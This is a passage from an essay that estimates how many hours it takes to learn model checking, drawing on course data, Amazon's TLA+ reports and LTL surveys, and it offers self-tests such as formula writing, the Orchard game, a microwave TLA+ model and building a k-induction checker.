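Läufer, Mertin and Thiruvathukal (2024), in *An Engaging Undergraduate Intro to Model Checking in Software Engineering Using TLA+*, come closest to a before-and-after measurement. Their course at Loyola University Chicago has 45 hours in class. They estimate that about 24 of these go to modelling, analysis and requirements, and most of the rest to testing and mathematical background. The average score on a 15-question survey rose from 3.0 to 4.1 among 19 students, and 84% reported a positive experience. Läufer and colleagues present the rise mainly as greater receptiveness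 to formal methods. They don't report asking students to write a specification unaided, so the survey can't show what the course enabled students to do.

### Reports from industry

The best-known figure comes from *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) report that engineers from entry level upwards learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks without training or other help, some of them in their own time.

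Two to three weeks is 80 to 120 hours at 40 hours a week, but only 20 to 45 hours for someone studying 10 to 15 hours a week in the evenings and at weekends. The article doesn't say how many people studied each way, so the claim could mean anything from about 20 to 120 hours.

An engineer who had designed the replication mechanisms of Amazon's DynamoDB database learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification of them in a couple of weeks. The model checker then found a fault that could lose customers' data. The fault had survived design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing, and the shortest run that showed it had 35 steps.

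But this engineer already knew the design intimately and had written informal proofs about it, so he had to learn only a notation and a tool. Someone who also has to work out how the system works and what it must guarantee will need longer.

Newcombe and colleagues also report that engineers succeeded, but not how many tried and gave up. One co-author had earlier tried to persuade colleagues to adopt TLA+ and found that engineers had almost no time for it unless they had a pressing need, so those who did learn it were probably unusually motivated. The article is meant to win people over, and it leaves out examples of specifications because the unfamiliar syntax might put off potential users.

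In a later account from the same company, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, however, Brooker and Desai write that many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ and become productive with it once formal methods spread beyond the first teams. They think this is because TLA+ looks more like mathematics than like the languages programmers know. Amazon now also uses P, a language in which developers describe a system as state machines that exchange messages.

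This second account deserves more weight as a guide to the average engineer. Brooker also co-wrote the 2015 article, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty, although both authors may want to promote P. They expect AI assistants to help developers write models and specifications, but offer no evidence that this shortens the learning. They also don't say how long the struggling engineers took, or whether P takes less time to learn.

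Other companies' reports add little to the estimate. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer, 2024) covers 16 papers chosen from 290 search results, and seven of the 16 cite the Amazon article. Its findings include no training times, though reports from Huawei and Thales mention a steep learning curve. Choosing the right level of detail for a model is another common difficulty. Bögli and colleagues warn that the papers they reviewed are probably biased towards success, since few companies publish accounts of a method that didn't work for them.

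### What exposure alone doesn't teach

The LTL surveys show what people can do after a known amount of teaching. Before the first survey by Greenman and colleagues, students had two lectures on LTL and SPIN and one lab in which they modelled the dining philosophers. The next year's class had four lectures, a lab and two assignments. That probably comes to 15 to 25 hours of work, though nobody recorded the hours.

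After that much work, the second class misjudged about one trace in eight, but nearly half of the formulas they wrote were wrong. The 29 researchers, some of whom had presumably first encountered LTL years earlier, got more than a quarter of theirs wrong. This last figure is rough because each researcher wrote only two formulas, for a total of at most 58.

Exposure seems to teach people the notation and how to follow a formula along a trace, but not how to notice when a formula they have written differs from what they meant. This is plausibly because ordinary use gives little feedback on such mistakes. For example, a model checker gives no error when a formula is missing a G. Similarly, students in the survey could check the syntax of their formulas but not whether they were correct. A researcher can therefore have a misconception for years without discovering it.

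If this is right, competence depends more on how many formulas a learner has compared with a correct one than on hours spent studying. Ten hours of writing formulas and using Spot to compare them with correct answers may teach more than another ten hours of lectures. This is an inference from the surveys, and nobody seems to have tested it.

### Estimates and self-tests

The hours below are for someone who can program and remembers some basic logic and set theory. None are measured. "Reported" means the range follows by simple arithmetic from a figure given by a university or company, and "inferred" means the range is a judgement.

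| Skill | Hours | Basis | Status | Self-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a formula | 10–20 | few trace mistakes after 15–25 hours of mixed work | inferred | write one satisfying and one violating trace for each of ten formulas |
| Writing a formula | 20–50 more | nearly half of formulas wrong after the same work | inferred | formalise ten sentences and compare the results with correct formulas in Spot |
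| Building a model | 20–120 | Amazon's two to three weeks | reported | rebuild the Orchard game without the published code |
| Running a tool and interpreting its answer | 10–30 | length of a short course with a practical | inferred | predict each counterexample for a model of a microwave oven |
| Proving or extending the theory | 125–360 | workloads of university courses | reported | write a small model checker and prove it correct |

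The first four rows total 60 to 220 hours. They overlap, because anyone who builds a model also writes formulas and runs a tool, but few people will be at the low end of every row. About 150 hours, the workload of a five-credit course, is a sensible amount to plan for. That is 30 weeks at five hours a week, or about four weeks full-time. Markov models and PCTL add another 20 to 90 hours.

The estimate for writing is the weakest because the surveys show that 15 to 25 hours isn't enough for most people, but not how many hours would be. The range for the theory covers only learning existing results. Devising a new checking method is research, and there is no sensible way to estimate how long it takes.

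#### Writing ten formulas

The test for writing formulas requires correct answers, which can come from another person or from textbook solutions. A learner should get all ten formulas right, which is demanding. If someone gets 72% of formulas right, as the researchers did, and their mistakes are independent, their chance of passing is 0.72¹⁰, or less than 4%. Even someone who gets 95% right passes only about 60% of the time, so one failure shouldn't discourage a learner.

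When Spot shows that a formula is wrong, the learner should also find out which misconception caused the error. Repeating the test with the same sentences proves little, because people remember the answers.

#### Rebuilding the Orchard game

The small version of the Orchard game is a good modelling test because its winning probability, 329/576, is known exactly. Stormvogel's version has 90 states, but another correct model may have fewer. For example, a modeller can leave out the separate states for the result of each roll by having the players choose, before rolling, which fruit they will pick if they roll a basket.

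Learners who get a different probability should work through the smallest positions by hand before trying the full game, where the answer should be about 0.631.

This test is limited because the rules of a board game define exactly what can happen, whereas someone modelling a real system must decide what to ignore. A learner who passes should then model something they know well, such as a program they wrote themselves, and check whether the model can reproduce a bug they have already fixed.

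#### Predicting counterexamples

The microwave exercise from Läufer and colleagues models an oven with a door, a timer, and radiation that is on or off. Users can open and close the door, add time, start the oven and cancel. At first, each control changes only its own variable. The learner then adds requirements one at a time, predicts what the TLC model checker will find, and repairs the model with the smallest possible change.

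1. The oven must never radiate with the door open. TLC finds a run in which the user presses start while the door is open, so the start button has to require a closed door.
2. The same requirement still fails, because the user can open the door while the oven is running. Opening the door now has to switch the radiation off.
3. A running oven must eventually turn off. TLC finds a run in which the timer simply stops ticking, so the model needs a fairness assumption for the tick.

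Suppose the model lets users add time while the oven is running. A run can then alternate forever between one tick and one press of the button that adds time. This run meets the fairness assumption because the timer keeps ticking, but the timer never reaches zero, so the oven never turns off. A learner who predicts this understands that fairness guarantees that a step keeps happening, not that the system reaches its goal.

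The modeller then has to decide whether this run is a fault. They could forbid adding time during heating, limit the total time, or assume that nobody presses the button forever. TLC can't make that decision, and a learner should be able to justify their choice.

#### Writing a model checker

Students in the TU Graz course build a simple model checker. They start with bounded model checking and then add k-induction, which can prove that a safety property holds for runs of any length. To do this, the checker shows that no run violates the property in its first k states, and then that any k consecutive states satisfying the property can only lead to another state that satisfies it.

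The second part considers every path in the model, including paths through states that the system can never reach, so it can fail even when the property is true. The learner should be able to construct a small example of this failure. One example has a starting state that only loops to itself and two unreachable states, one good and one bad. The good state can loop to itself or move to the bad one. The property holds on every run, but for any k there is a path of k good states that leads to the bad one. Requiring the k states to be different solves the problem here.

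A learner can test the finished program by comparing its results with NuSMV's on a few dozen small models. To test their understanding, they can borrow the format of Dresden's exam and explain to someone who may interrupt why the algorithm is correct, speaking for 30 minutes without notes.

### How background changes the estimates

A background in reinforcement learning helps most with probability. People who already know MDPs and the Bellman equation can skip or skim much of the Oxford course, which might save a third to a half of the 20 to 90 hours for Markov models. Programming experience should make the Orchard test quicker. A reinforcement learning background probably saves no time on learning to read and write formulas, and people who have one need to unlearn some habits, such as discounting.

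A background in logic should cut the time in the first row to perhaps five hours, and it removes much of the preparation needed for the theory. But it does little to prevent mistakes in writing formulas. The surveyed students made such mistakes while taking an upper-level course in applied logic, and so did the researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. Logicians who have never programmed may also find modelling slow. Amazon's engineers, by contrast, knew their systems well but were new to the notation, and by the company's own account some of them got results quickly.

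People with neither background need to learn some basics first. Students at Loyola had taken five introductory courses, including one on discrete mathematics, and the course still began with a three-week review. For someone who can program but has never studied logic, another 20 to 40 hours is a plausible guess for the practical skills, and the first chapter of Huth and Ryan covers much of what they need. Those who can't program yet need to learn that first, which will take far longer.

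Learning the theory takes much longer. Dresden expects its bachelor's students to know the content of seven earlier modules, which cover algorithms, automata, logic and complexity, and four areas of mathematics. If each module were worth five credits, at 30 hours per credit, the seven would take 1,050 hours, about three times the workload of the model-checking course. A learner studying alone could skip much of the algebra and analysis, but would still need the automata theory, the logic and, for Markov models, the probability.
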